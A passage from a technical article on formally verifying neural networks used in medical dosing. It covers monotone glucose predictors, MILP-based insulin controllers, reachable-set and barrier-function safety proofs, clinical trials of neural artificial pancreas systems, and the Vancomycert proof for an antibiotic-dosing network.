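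Kushner and colleagues concluded that monotonicity over a large range of inputs is hard to guarantee without this kind of combined restriction on structure and weights. But the restriction also excludes some networks that are perfectly monotone. Take the toy predictor and change its last weight from 30 to 10:

y = 150 − 20·h1 + 10·h2

The forecast now falls by 20 mg/dL per unit up to a dose of 0.6 and by 10 per unit after that, so it never rises. The network would still fail the sign rule because the route from insulin through h2 to the output has only positive weights, so a developer who wants to use such a network needs the solver.

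The sign limits also constrain the shape of M3's response. A ReLU network whose weights after the first layer are all zero or positive computes a convex function, so each additional unit of insulin lowers the forecast by no more than the unit before it. Whether this shape fits real patients has to be tested, but M3 lost no accuracy on these records.

### What the right direction leaves open

The no-change forecast in the table satisfies monotonicity because it does not depend on insulin. A predictor can therefore pass the check and still be useless for choosing a dose. Monotonicity forbids predicted glucose from rising as insulin increases, but does not require it to fall by any minimum amount.

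This gap is a concern for M3 because it learned from the same records as the other two. Where the missing meals make insulin appear to raise glucose, training pushes the insulin weights towards the forbidden sign, and the procedure resets them to zero. The network's forecast then doesn't respond to insulin in those cases, when it should show a fall. M3's forecasts did respond less to insulin than those of M1 and M2. Some of that difference is surely an improvement, because M2's responses were so extreme, but a controller that underestimates the effect of insulin will tend to give too much of it.

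M3 also cannot account for a bolus from 45 minutes ago, because its inputs go back only half an hour. Two patients with the same recent readings and doses get the same forecast even if one has 6 U still active from an earlier bolus, and monotonicity holds for both.

The forecasting error is also large. The RMSE of 46 mg/dL exceeds the 40 mg/dL between a comfortable glucose level of 110 and hypoglycaemia. In the counterexample above, M2 forecast at least 181 mg/dL for a patient whose glucose was 43, which could lead a controller to give insulin during a hypoglycaemic episode. A monotone network could make the same forecast.

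### Keeping the forecast close to a trusted model

One way to control the size of the response is to tie the network to a reference model that already behaves sensibly. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints*, do this with a wrapper around the network. The reference model M can be a set of physiological equations or a simulator whose inner workings are unknown. The method has three steps:

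1. An algorithm picks representative points, called memories, from the possible inputs. Each memory defines a cell, which contains the inputs that are closer to it than to its neighbours.
2. In each cell, the method runs M on sampled inputs and records the lowest and highest outputs, Lo and Up.
3. The wrapper squeezes the network's raw output f(s) into that band:

forecast(s) = Lo + σ(f(s))·(Up − Lo)

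Here, s is the input and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Whatever the network computes, the forecast can't leave the band.

The forecast is guaranteed to differ from M(s) by less than L·d, where d is the size of the cell and L is the most that M's output can change per unit of change in its input. Lo and Up are values that M takes in the cell. Since M is continuous, it also takes every value between them somewhere in the cell, including the forecast, and it cannot change by more than L·d from there to s. Sampling may miss M's true extremes, but this only makes the band narrower. Smaller cells bring the forecast closer to M.

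The wrapper can reduce accuracy somewhat. Sridhar and colleagues prove that if the raw network is always within ε of the truth, the wrapped one is within 2ε plus a term that shrinks with the size of the cells. They assume the truth lies close to M. If M is wrong about a patient, the wrapper still keeps the network close to M.

For their artificial pancreas test, they trained a network on data from one virtual patient in the UVA/Padova simulator. It forecast glucose 25 minutes ahead from ten past values each of glucose, insulin and meals. M1 to M3 did not have meals as an input. The reference was a linear model with negative weights on insulin, which makes it monotone in insulin by the same sign argument as for M3.

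The team then raised the insulin in each test trace by a random amount between 0.6 and 1.0 and recorded any increase in the forecast. The paper gives no units for the results.

| Predictor | Largest increase found | Average increase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.84 | 1.315 |
| Network trained with a penalty for departing from the reference | 3.81 | 1.245 |
| Wrapped network, 1,000 memories | 0.92 | 0.0092 |
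| Wrapped network, 2,000 memories | 0.18 | 0.0026 |

The penalty had almost no effect, while the wrapper removed most of the problem. Some violations remained because a network can be close to a monotone model without being monotone itself. If M forecasts 120 mg/dL for one dose and 118 for a larger one, and the wrapper allows a distance of 5, the network may forecast 117 for the first dose and 121 for the larger one. Random testing found no increase larger than 0.18, but a solver might.

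M3 can't respond in the wrong direction, but its response may be far too small. The wrapper keeps the response near that of a reference model but permits small moves in the wrong direction. A developer could in principle combine a monotone network with a reference model, but would need to set the bands carefully, because a jump between neighbouring cells could bring the violations back.

### Newer predictors with physiology built in

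Since then, researchers have mostly tried to build physiological knowledge into the network itself. Roquemen-Echeverri, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics*, apply the two-copy check to a digital twin, a model that simulates one person's glucose over several hours. Its core consists of ten small networks that follow the structure of a physiological simulator. For example, one tracks the insulin under the skin and another tracks the glucose in the blood.

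The properties come from the simulator's equations. The amount of insulin under the skin should rise faster when the pump delivers more, and more slowly when a lot is already there. The team ran the two-copy maximisation for each property with a commercial MILP solver. Each network has a single hidden layer of 60 to 248 neurons, many more than M1 has, but takes only two to five inputs.

Two of the ten networks passed every check. The other eight had violations that the team considers insignificant, the largest being 0.02 mg/dL for the blood-glucose network. Because the solver's precision is limited, the team counted any violation smaller than the smallest change in the training data as zero, so a network could pass despite violations that small.

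These results don't prove that more insulin lowers glucose in the twin as a whole. In the simulator's equations, insulin moves glucose from the blood into the tissues, and glucose in the tissues flows back into the blood. Both directions are physiologically correct, but together they create a path by which more insulin could raise blood glucose. Whether insulin lowers blood glucose overall depends on the sizes of the flows, and the checks cover only their directions.

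The checks also leave out the network that personalizes the twin. This network, with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 neurons, learns from an individual's records and adds a correction to the rate at which glucose changes. Insulin's effect is one of its inputs, so the correction could in principle reverse what the verified networks compute. Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues built 394 such twins and report an RMSE of 41 mg/dL at 60 minutes. That is slightly better than M3's 46, but the patients were different.

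*PMB-NN* (Zhang, Que and Wang, 2026) trains a network with a penalty for deviating from a small equation-based model in which insulin can only lower glucose. The network alone produces the final forecast, so the forecast isn't guaranteed to follow the equations. *HardNet* (2024) contrasts such penalties with constraints that are guaranteed to hold because they are built into the network.

The team tested how the forecasts responded to insulin, using records from 25 people who used automated insulin delivery. They added a 2 U correction bolus to the inputs at moments when glucose was at least 180 mg/dL, then checked whether the forecast fell or stayed the same. For the typical participant, it did in 85% of cases, compared with 71% for the same network trained without the penalty. The equation-based model scored 100% because the signs in its equations guarantee this result, but its forecasts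 were less accurate.

Three other standard designs did much worse. A transformer scored 41%, and two recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM, scored 11% and 1%. In the older trial data, the violations were smallest when glucose was high. Automated delivery may have changed that, because the pump gives more insulin when glucose is high or rising, which creates a new false association between insulin and high glucose. Even with the penalty, the 2 U bolus lowered the typical forecast at 60 minutes by only 3.9 mg/dL.

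Again, a model's accuracy did not show whether it had learned the correct direction of insulin's effect on glucose. On the records that included background insulin, the GRU had the lowest median error of all the models at 30 and 60 minutes.

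## Neural networks that choose insulin doses

An inaccurate glucose forecast can harm a patient once software uses it to set a dose. In 2018, Dutta and colleagues designed a controller that runs several forecasting networks and picks the insulin doses that lead to the best forecasts. Researchers at the University of Virginia later tested a network that computes the dose directly, in a study of people with type 1 diabetes. A closed-loop proof covering a whole night exists for a much simpler controller, which switches between five fixed insulin rates and contains no network.

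### Choosing doses from three forecasts

Dutta and colleagues trained three networks for each patient, each with two hidden layers of eight neurons, to forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead. One forecasts the mean. Another forecasts an upper quantile, a level that glucose should exceed at most 5% of the time. The third forecasts a lower quantile, a level that glucose should fall below at most 20% of the time. The mean network was off by about 7 mg/dL on average, which is close to the sensor's error. For two of the 17 patients in the clinical data, the team could not get the error below 12 mg/dL.

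Every five minutes, the controller solves a MILP that contains all three networks in the ReLU encoding. The past readings and doses are fixed, and the solver chooses the future doses subject to these constraints:

- The mean forecast at the end of the plan lies in a goal range, which in the experiments was within 40 mg/dL of a target of 140.
- At the end of the plan, the lower-quantile forecast is at least 70 mg/dL and the upper-quantile forecast is at most 210.
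- Each dose lies between zero and a maximum rate, set at 12 U per hour for the clinical data and 24 U per hour for virtual patients.
- Total insulin, including what the patient received over the past three hours, stays under a cap. The cap over 3.5 hours was 7 U for the clinical data and 5 U for virtual patients.
- Every forecast equals the output of the network that produces it, which takes one constraint for each of the three networks.

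The solver picks the qualifying schedule whose final mean forecast is closest to 140 mg/dL. The pump delivers only the first dose. Five minutes later the sensor supplies a new reading and the calculation starts again, so the controller can correct for earlier forecasting errors. The slowest calculation took 4.65 seconds.

The solver here searches for one schedule that suits one patient at one moment, so its answer, unlike a verifier's, applies only to that moment.

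When no schedule satisfies every constraint, the controller drops the limit on the upper-quantile forecast and, if that does not help, the goal range for the mean. If there is still no solution, it returns to the patient's basal rate or stops insulin. It therefore never adopts a plan whose lower-quantile forecast ends below 70. In the simulations based on clinical data, about 6% of the calculations ended with the pump switched off.

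No schedule from the solver can exceed the maximum rate or the cap on total insulin, even if the forecasts are wrong. The glucose limits hold only for the forecast values, so actual glucose can still go outside them.

### Why the lower forecast is not a floor

Training sets the quantiles with a penalty that weights errors above and below the forecast differently. For the upper quantile, each mg/dL by which real glucose exceeds the forecast adds 0.95 to the penalty, and each mg/dL by which it falls short adds 0.05. Raising the forecast reduces the total penalty as long as more than 5% of the real values lie above it, so training settles at the level that 5% of the real values exceed. For the lower quantile, the weights are 0.8 for values below the forecast and 0.2 for values above.

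Even a perfectly trained network for the lower quantile would forecast too high a glucose level one time in five. Dutta and colleagues tried to reduce this to one time in twenty, matching the upper quantile, but the resulting network's forecasts were too inaccurate to use. The limit against hypoglycaemia is therefore looser than the limit against high glucose, although hypoglycaemia is the more urgent danger.

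The one-in-five figure is also an average over the training data. A network could be wrong every time in some rare situation and still have an acceptable average if it was right on nearly every ordinary night. The clinical data made this more likely for low glucose. The team discarded every night on which a patient had needed carbohydrates to treat a low, so the lower-quantile network had few examples of the events it was supposed to prevent.

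The records came from a home trial of a pump that stops insulin when it predicts low glucose. On nights when the pump did this, the records show glucose falling after insulin stopped, so a network trained on them could wrongly learn that less insulin lowers glucose. Dutta and colleagues did not require their networks to be monotonic, and the networks have the split structure that later failed Kushner and colleagues' monotonicity check. If the lower-quantile network learned this error, the solver could satisfy the glucose limit of 70 by adding insulin.

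The 30-minute forecasts are also too short to capture most of a dose's effect, because insulin takes 20 to 30 minutes just to reach the bloodstream. The team had tried forecasting only five minutes ahead, but those networks repeated the current reading. For plans longer than half an hour, the controller feeds its mean forecasts back into the networks as if they were sensor readings, and the lower-quantile network doesn't account for the errors in those forecasts.

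### A network in place of the patient

Dutta and colleagues tested the controller only in simulation. For the clinical data, they simulated the patient with another neural network, trained on the same records as the controller's mean network. For the virtual patients, they used the Dalla Man model, the set of equations behind the UVA/Padova simulator. Each virtual patient ate two meals of random size, some as large as 135 grams of carbohydrate, without announcing them to the controller.

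| | Clinical data | Virtual patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 15 | 6 |
| Trials per patient | 100 | 180 |
| Length of a trial | 7.5 hours | 8.5 hours |
| Trials with hypoglycaemia, average per patient | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Trials with high glucose, average per patient | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Time in range | 68.9% | 92.95% |

The paper's introduction gives an average time in range of 73.2% over 2,580 simulations. The table has the same number of trials, but averaging the two results gives 79.0% when weighted by trials and 75.8% when weighted by patients, so neither weighting explains the 73.2% figure.

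The 92.95% figure comes from the better of the two tests, because equations written by physiologists determined how the patient responded. The test still favoured the controller, whose networks had trained on 500 simulated runs of each of the same virtual patients.

With the clinical data, the controller and the simulated patient were trained on the same records, so they probably share the same errors. If the records make insulin look weaker than it is, the controller gives too much and the simulated patient's blood sugar barely falls. Neither network was trained on many episodes of severely low blood sugar. Dutta and colleagues concede that this set-up may produce better results than a real patient would, but add that a learned patient model also introduces extra noise.

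The simulated patients also behaved in ways that real ones do not. In about a third of the runs, glucose began to swing by more than 20 mg/dL every five minutes, and the swings grew. Many of these runs started from a history with a jump, probably caused by a sensor calibration. Each run lasted 450 minutes, and the swings started after 221 minutes on average and never before 135. The 68.9% therefore probably includes many hours in which the simulated patient no longer resembled a real one.

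### A proof for a whole night

*Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) proves that glucose stays above 70 all night under a controller simple enough to fit in a small table. The controller reads the sensor every five minutes and sets one of five insulin rates. The paper tries two sets of rates but gives no units for them.

| Sensed glucose (mg/dL) | Rate, strategy I | Rate, strategy II |
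|---|---|---|
| Below about 75 | 0 | 0 |
| About 80 to 115 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| About 120 to 175 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| About 180 to 295 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Above about 300 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Between bands, the controller keeps its current rate, so that it does not flip back and forth when glucose hovers near a boundary.

The Dalla Man model represents the patient with ten state variables, such as blood glucose and insulin under the skin. The night lasts 12 hours. It begins with a meal of 50 to 90 grams and a glucose level of 120 to 160 mg/dL, and the patient eats nothing more. The sensor may be wrong by up to 10 mg/dL in either direction, and its errors may follow any pattern.

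The proof computes the reachable set, meaning all the states the patient model can enter from these starting conditions. A program called Flow* does this in five-minute steps:

1. It takes the set of possible states at the start of the step and a fixed insulin rate.
2. It encloses every solution of the equations over the next five minutes in a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error.
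3. At the end of the step, it reads off the range of possible glucose values and widens it by 10 mg/dL on each side for sensor error.
4. If the widened range touches more than one band of the controller's table, it splits the set and continues each part with its own insulin rate.
5. It merges the parts that belong to the same moment into a single box before the next step.

Without merging, the number of sets could double at every step, reaching 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, after the 144 steps in twelve hours. But merging two sets into a box loses the relationships between variables. Suppose one set has high glucose and plenty of active insulin, and the other has low glucose and little active insulin. The box around both also contains low glucose with plenty of active insulin, a dangerous state that neither set contains.

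As with any incomplete verifier, the computed set is too large, so if it crosses a limit, the question stays open until a simulation finds a real violation. Chen and colleagues checked three properties:

| | Strategy I | Strategy II |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose never falls below 70 mg/dL | Proved | Proved |
| Glucose never rises above 300 mg/dL | Not proved, though simulations found no violation | Proved |
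| Glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL in the last two hours | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Computing time without sensor error | 239 s | 316 s |
| Computing time with sensor error | 264 s | 223 s |

Strategy II therefore avoids both extremes all night, although the patient may wake up with high glucose. Finding five rates that satisfy all three properties was still an open problem when the paper was published.

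The theorem covers only one virtual patient, because the equations use a single published set of parameters. It does not account for exercise, manual insulin doses, or the body's hormonal response to low glucose. Its assumptions also exclude a sensor that reads 30 mg/dL too high. Chen and colleagues note that no algorithm can be expected to handle large sensor errors, because it cannot distinguish a faulty reading from a correct one.

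The meal model is a less obvious weakness. The original equations for digestion were awkward for Flow*, so the team replaced them with a curve made of quadratic pieces. The curve gives the rate at which glucose from food enters the blood, and it can be off by about 0.03 per gram of carbohydrate in the model's units. Chen and colleagues call the difference tiny, but by their own formula the curve peaks at only about 0.10, so the error could reach nearly a third of the peak. They did not add this error to the computed sets, arguing that the original equations themselves only approximate laboratory measurements. The theorem therefore holds for the simplified meal model but not necessarily for the simulator's original one.

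They also describe an earlier exhaustive proof for a controller intended for use during surgery. Unlike the overnight proof, it covered whole ranges of patient parameters, but it left out meals and sensor noise.

### Putting a neural network in the loop

Replacing the table of five rates with a neural network makes the calculation harder, because at every step the verifier must compute which doses the network could give for a whole set of patient states. If the verifier treats the dose as independent of the state, the error grows quickly.

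Let x be the distance of glucose from its target, and suppose the controller's dose always removes half of it:

u = 0.5·x, and x_next = x − u

If glucose starts within 10 mg/dL of the target, it is within 0.01 mg/dL of the target after ten steps. Suppose a verifier tracks only separate ranges for x and u, −10 to 10 and −5 to 5. It has to allow for x = 10 together with u = −5, so its bound after one step is 15 mg/dL. The bound grows by half at each step and reaches 577 mg/dL after ten, so this verifier cannot prove that the loop is safe, even though it is.

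Better tools track how the dose depends on the state. *Vancomycert* (2026) names two, NNV and Verisig 2.0, which carry reachable sets through the network and the physical model together. Their errors still compound from step to step, so they cannot give guarantees for unlimited time. An insulin controller's memory makes the analysis harder. A network that reads three hours of glucose and insulin at five-minute intervals has more than 70 inputs, and the reachable set has to describe all of them as well as the patient's ten state variables.

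Dutta and colleagues' controller would be even harder to verify, because it computes each dose by solving an optimisation problem that contains three networks. A verifier would have to determine which doses the solver could return for every possible history.

It is unclear whether anyone has published a closed-loop proof for an insulin controller that is a neural network. *Vancomycert* proves safety for a neural controller that doses an antibiotic.

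*Data-Driven Robust Control Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ngo, 2020) offers a different kind of guarantee for glucose control, one of stability. The method learns from data how uncertain the patient's response is, then computes a control policy by solving a set of matrix inequalities. The policy keeps the closed loop stable as long as the patient's response stays within the estimated uncertainty. Stability means roughly that glucose settles after a disturbance, but it may still fall below 70 mg/dL before it settles.

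### Limits outside the network

Engineers can instead leave the network unverified and put a short piece of ordinary code between it and the pump. The code, called a shield, checks each proposed dose and reduces it when necessary. Any proof about the shield holds whichever controller proposes the doses.

A fixed cap on insulin is the simplest shield, but it does not by itself keep glucose above 70 mg/dL. If one unit lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, the 7 U that Dutta and colleagues allowed over 3.5 hours could lower it by 280 mg/dL. Stopping the pump once glucose reads low may also be too late.

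A better shield counts the insulin that is still active. A toy patient model shows how the proof works. Let G be glucose, I the active insulin in units, and S the fall in glucose that each unit causes. In each step an amount a of the active insulin takes effect, food and the liver add d (zero or more), and the pump delivers u:

G_next = G − S·a + d

I_next = I − a + u

Define the reserve R as the distance to 70 mg/dL that would remain if all the active insulin took effect at once:

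R = G − S·I − 70

Substituting the two equations gives

R_next = R + d − S·u

The amount a cancels out, because insulin that takes effect lowers G and S·I equally. The shield limits every dose to u ≤ R/S. If R starts at zero or above, it stays there after every step. G is then always at least 70 + S·I, so it never falls below 70. This holds for unlimited time, and the proof doesn't require computing reachable sets. Control engineers call a quantity such as R a barrier function.

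For a patient at 180 mg/dL with 1.5 U still active and S = 40, the reserve is 180 − 60 − 70 = 50, so the shield allows at most 1.25 U, whatever dose the network outputs. But S is an estimate. If each unit actually lowers this patient's glucose by 60 mg/dL, the 2.75 U in the body after that dose could bring it down to 15 mg/dL, which is life-threatening. Exercise also invalidates the proof, because it removes glucose from the blood and makes d negative. Setting S to 60 would be safer, but the shield would then allow only a third of a unit, and a patient whose true value was 40 would spend longer with high glucose.

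Shields that rely on forecasts can also fail when sensor noise makes the forecasts wrong. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier test of a pump that shuts off when it predicts low glucose. A search program ran the complete control software against a simulated patient and looked for sensor errors that would make it fail. It found noise patterns that led to wrong forecasts, so the pump did not shut off or restart when it should have. It did not find a case in which the pump gave excess insulin to a patient whose glucose was already low, but this again does not prove that no such case exists.

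### A neural controller tested in people

The University of Virginia's Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP) uses a trained neural network to copy an existing controller called UMPC. UMPC uses model predictive control, the same general approach as Dutta and colleagues' controller. Its patient model consists of differential equations, according to the registry entry that Syfrah reproduces.

The network copies UMPC to reduce the computing power needed. University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports that UMPC's calculations are demanding for the small processor in an insulin pump, and that the network needed about a sixth of the computation.

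Kovatchev, Castillo and colleagues compared the two controllers and published the results in *Diabetes Technology & Therapeutics* in 2024. The trial was meant to test safety and feasibility, according to its protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023). Fifteen adults stayed at a hotel and used both controllers in random order, and everyone knew which controller was running. They used each for 20 hours according to the university's account, but the planned time was 18 hours in the registry entry copied in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*. Before this trial, UMPC had already been tested in three randomised trials under a US permission to test an unapproved device in people.

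Time in range was 86% with the network and 87% with UMPC. Over 20 hours, the difference comes to 12 minutes.

This is good evidence that the copy works about as well as the original under ordinary conditions, but much weaker evidence about rare failures. Fifteen people for 20 hours each is 12.5 days of use. Even if no serious event occurred in that time, by the usual statistical rule for zero events the true rate could be as high as one event every four days of use.

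The University of Virginia account mentions neither software limits on the network's doses nor a formal proof. Kovatchev calls the study the first clinical trial of an artificial pancreas in which an extensively trained neural network delivered the insulin.

### Longer trials and a smaller network

The same university has since developed AIDANET (Automated Insulin Delivery as Adaptive Network). It is designed for fully closed-loop control, in which the user doesn't announce meals. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe a crossover study of 35 adults in which fully automated control kept time in range above 70% over 24 hours. Adding a feature that anticipated meals did not significantly improve glucose levels after eating.

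*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports a pilot of AIDANET with a network small enough for existing pump hardware. Six adults spent a week on their usual treatment and a week on AIDANET. The sessions were less controlled than NAP's. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)*, participants were to spend about 36 hours in a hotel and then seven days at home with remote monitoring.

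| | Usual treatment | AIDANET |
|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose (mg/dL) | 168 | 161 |
| Time in range | 63.3% | 66.4% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 0.9% | 1.6% |

No serious adverse events occurred. Time with glucose below 70 mg/dL rose from about 13 to 23 minutes a day, which is still within the usual clinical targets. With six participants, the increase could be due to chance. The AIDANET week included one day of carbohydrate counting and one day with a simplified meal bolus. On the days without meal announcements, time in range was 67.7%, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*.

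Larger trials have followed. *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop* compares AIDANET, used without meal announcements, with participants' usual hybrid systems in 34 adults and adolescents at three sites. TrialX's *AIDANET At Home Study* describes a study that is recruiting adults and has four-week phases, and its *AIDANET Pediatrics* describes one with up to 24 children aged 6 to 13.

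### How closely the copy matches

The miniature network takes up 11 Kb of storage, compared with about 3,500 Kb for the original. Its developers checked it by running it on past records and comparing its doses with the original's. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that the doses differed by less than 0.0317 U in 99% of cases and never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL.

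A difference of 0.0317 U is trivial for one dose. If the network gave that much extra insulin every five minutes, the excess would reach 1 U after about two hours and 40 minutes, although the controller would normally detect the falling glucose and reduce the dose. The remaining 1% matters more, because a controller that doses every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day and about three of them would fall outside the limit. The figure does not measure how far outside they would be.

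The corresponding property for a proof is

for all x in P: |N(x) − C(x)| ≤ ε

where N is the small network, C the original controller, P the set of plausible inputs and ε the largest acceptable difference in dose. A verifier could use the side-by-side method of the monotonicity check, with the two controllers in place of the two copies. That is feasible only if C is something a solver can encode. For an original of 3,500 Kb it would probably be slow, and if C solves an optimisation problem for each dose, the encoding becomes much harder.

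Checking simpler properties involves only the small network. Two examples are that no dose exceeds a stated maximum and that the network gives no insulin whenever the latest reading is below 70. If Kb means kilobytes and each weight takes four bytes, 11 Kb holds about 2,800 weights. The aircraft networks that Reluplex handled in 2017 were several times larger. If the insulin network uses ReLUs or similar activations, a complete verifier would have a realistic chance of proving or refuting both properties. The abstract of the six-person pilot reports no such proof.

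## A vancomycin dosing network with a proof for unlimited time

*Vancomycert*, a case study that Sirman and colleagues published in June 2026, covers a neural controller that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe bacterial infections. Its proof holds for any number of doses and any length of time, whereas the overnight insulin proof covered twelve hours and a controller without a neural network. Too little vancomycin leaves the infection untreated, and too much can permanently damage the kidneys. Hospitals often miss the target level even though they measure the drug in patients' blood. In one retrospective study that Sirman and colleagues cite, the drug damaged the kidneys of 31.7% of patients.

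*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the software behind the proof and presents the same case with more of its numbers.

### The controller and the patient model

The network takes five inputs: the concentration of vancomycin in the blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 ReLU neurons, and a single output, the next dose. The controller gives a dose every 12 hours.

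The training data came from a simulation of 50 invented patients over 24 days. A hand-written rule chose each simulated dose, and the network learned to imitate the rule from roughly 2,400 examples. Sirman and colleagues note that real patient data could replace the simulated data.

The proof uses a one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single well-mixed volume. A swallowed dose passes from the gut into this volume at a rate proportional to the amount still in the gut. The body then clears the drug at a rate proportional to its concentration. Three constants describe a patient: the absorption rate ka, the elimination rate ke and the volume Vd. A dose D produces this concentration after t hours:

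C(D, t) = D·ka / (Vd·(ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t))

The concentration rises while absorption is faster than elimination, peaks at t* = ln(ka/ke) / (ka − ke), and then falls. The formula applies only when ka and ke differ, because otherwise it divides by zero.

With illustrative values of ka = 1 per hour, ke = 0.1 per hour and Vd = 50 litres, the concentration peaks at 2.303 / 0.9, or about 2.56 hours. The two exponentials are then 0.774 and 0.077, and their difference is multiplied by 1/45 for each milligram of the dose. The peak concentration is therefore about 0.0155 mg/L per mg, so a dose of 1,000 mg would peak at 15.5 mg/L.

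For several doses, the model adds up their separate contributions. When clearance is proportional to concentration, each dose decays as if the others were absent, so this sum is exact. Sirman and colleagues call it an over-estimate because the body clears more drug when the concentration is high, but the model already includes that effect, so the sum adds no safety margin.

### One condition for each dose

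The goal is to prove that the vancomycin concentration never exceeds a ceiling, C_safe, no matter how many doses are given. A network verifier can't check this directly, because the claim covers infinitely many points in time and involves exponentials. Sirman and colleagues reduce it to a condition on a single decision.

Suppose the concentration is c when the network chooses a dose. If the body has already absorbed most of the earlier doses, their contribution can only fall from here. The new dose adds at most its own peak. The ceiling is therefore safe until the next dose if

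c + K·N(x) ≤ C_safe

where x is the set of five inputs, N(x) is the dose the network chooses and K is the peak concentration per milligram.

In the example K is 0.0155. The blood already contains 12 mg/L and the ceiling is 20 mg/L, so a new dose can add at most 8 mg/L. The largest dose the condition allows is therefore 8 / 0.0155, or about 517 mg. The condition is somewhat cautious because it adds the new dose's peak to the old drug's starting level, although the old drug declines as the new dose arrives. If the body has fully absorbed the earlier doses, the highest concentration after 517 mg is about 17.7 mg/L.

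This condition is linear in the dose, which makes it suitable for a solver. The exponentials contain only the patient's constants. Once these are fixed, K is a number, and the condition compares a weighted sum of one input and the output with a limit. K is usually irrational, so the developers replace its exponentials with slightly rounded values that can only raise the calculated peak. They prove separately that the rounding has this effect.

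### The solver's check

The developers state the condition in Vehicle, a small language for writing properties of neural networks. Vehicle translates the condition into queries for Marabou, a complete verifier developed from Reluplex, and into statements for the proof about the patient. Both translations come from one file, which reduces the risk that the two proofs are about different properties.

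The check covers every combination of inputs within these ranges:

- concentration from 0 to C_safe
- temperature from 36.5 to 40 °C
- white blood cell count from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre
- age from 18 to 89 years
- weight from 50 to 100 kg

Marabou found no counterexample.

Marabou can search for inputs that bring the concentration to the ceiling or above it, but it can't limit the search to those strictly above it. The developers therefore required strict versions of the property, in which the sum stays below the ceiling and the dose is greater than zero. No network can satisfy both when the concentration is already at the ceiling, so they split the range. The strict conditions apply up to 99% of the ceiling. From 99% to 100%, the dose must be below a tiny value ε, which the proof counts as zero. A real device would need the same rounding rule, because the network never outputs a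 dose of exactly zero.

Daggitt and colleagues use ka = 4.5, ke = 3.5, Vd = 10, a ceiling of 30 and a dosing interval of 2, all without units. If time is in hours, the body clears half the drug every 12 minutes and the patient takes a dose every two hours. Whatever the unit of time, less than 1% of a dose's peak remains when the next dose is due, so the drug hardly builds up from dose to dose. The solver's check still covers every concentration up to the ceiling.

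The paper's sample command gives ka as 3.5 and ke as 4.5, the reverse of the values in the file the software generated. This is probably a slip in the text, but the check does rely on someone entering the constants correctly. If someone swapped them throughout the check, it would accept doses up to 29% too large.

### Why the ceiling holds forever

The rest of the argument is a proof of about 1,200 lines, written by people in Rocq (formerly Coq), a proof assistant that checks each step. The proof uses induction, showing that a statement holds for the first dose and that if it holds for one dose, it holds for the next.

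1. After the first dose, the condition limits the peak to C_safe − c, so the dose cannot exceed the ceiling by itself.
2. Now assume that the total has stayed at or below the ceiling through some number of doses, and that the controller gives one more.
3. Up to the moment of the new dose, the assumption already covers the total.
4. At that moment the total is some value c′ between zero and the ceiling. This lies inside the range that Marabou checked, so the condition applies to the new dose.
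5. Afterwards, the earlier doses contribute at most c′, because each has passed its peak. The new dose contributes at most its own peak. The condition keeps the sum of the two at or below C_safe.

Step 5 restores the assumption in step 2, so the argument can repeat indefinitely. Unlike a reachable-set calculation, it accumulates no errors.

The proof also requires that the dose is never negative, because a negative dose in the formula would subtract drug from the blood. Marabou checks this as a separate property.

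Step 5 depends on the dosing interval being at least as long as the time to peak. Suppose a patient with the illustrative constants has no vancomycin in their system and takes the largest dose the condition permits, about 1,292 mg. After one hour the concentration is 15.4 mg/L and still rising. If the network set another dose then, the condition would allow 296 mg more, because it assumes the first dose can contribute no more than 15.4 mg/L. The total would then reach about 24.4 mg/L. With 12 hours between doses, the concentration from the first dose peaks well before the second dose. Daggitt and colleagues consider this restriction on the interval plausible in practice, and it clearly is for these constants.

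### Drug that was present at the start

The theorem begins with a patient whose drug concentration, c, can be anything up to the ceiling. The network uses c in choosing the first dose, and the definitions don't use it again. The total includes only the doses the controller has given, so it leaves out the drug that was already in the patient's body.

The written proof contains the same omission. For the first dose, Daggitt and colleagues derive a limit on c plus the new dose, then drop c because removing a non-negative number cannot break the limit. They call the starting case trivial, saying the concentration is always zero, but that is true only if the patient has had no vancomycin.

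Twelve hours after the patient with 12 mg/L receives 517 mg, the blood contains about 7.1 mg/L, with 3.6 from the original drug and 3.5 from the new dose. The theorem's total includes only the 3.5 mg/L from the new dose. A device that calculated the concentration this way, from its own dose log, could then give up to 1,068 mg and raise the patient's level to about 22 mg/L. A device that measured the blood concentration would give at most 835 mg, which is safe.

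The per-dose condition is strong enough to cover this case because it limits c plus the new peak for every c. Adding the starting drug to the total should therefore fix the theorem with little change to the induction, if the starting drug has already passed its peak. The theorem would still not cover a patient who swallowed a dose shortly before the controller took over.

### Patients who differ from the constants

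The Rocq proof holds for any positive ka, ke and Vd, as long as ka and ke differ and the dosing interval is long enough. Sirman and colleagues therefore describe the result as generic over patients. But each Marabou run checks the network for only one set of numerical values for these constants, so a patient with different values requires another run, which the network may fail.

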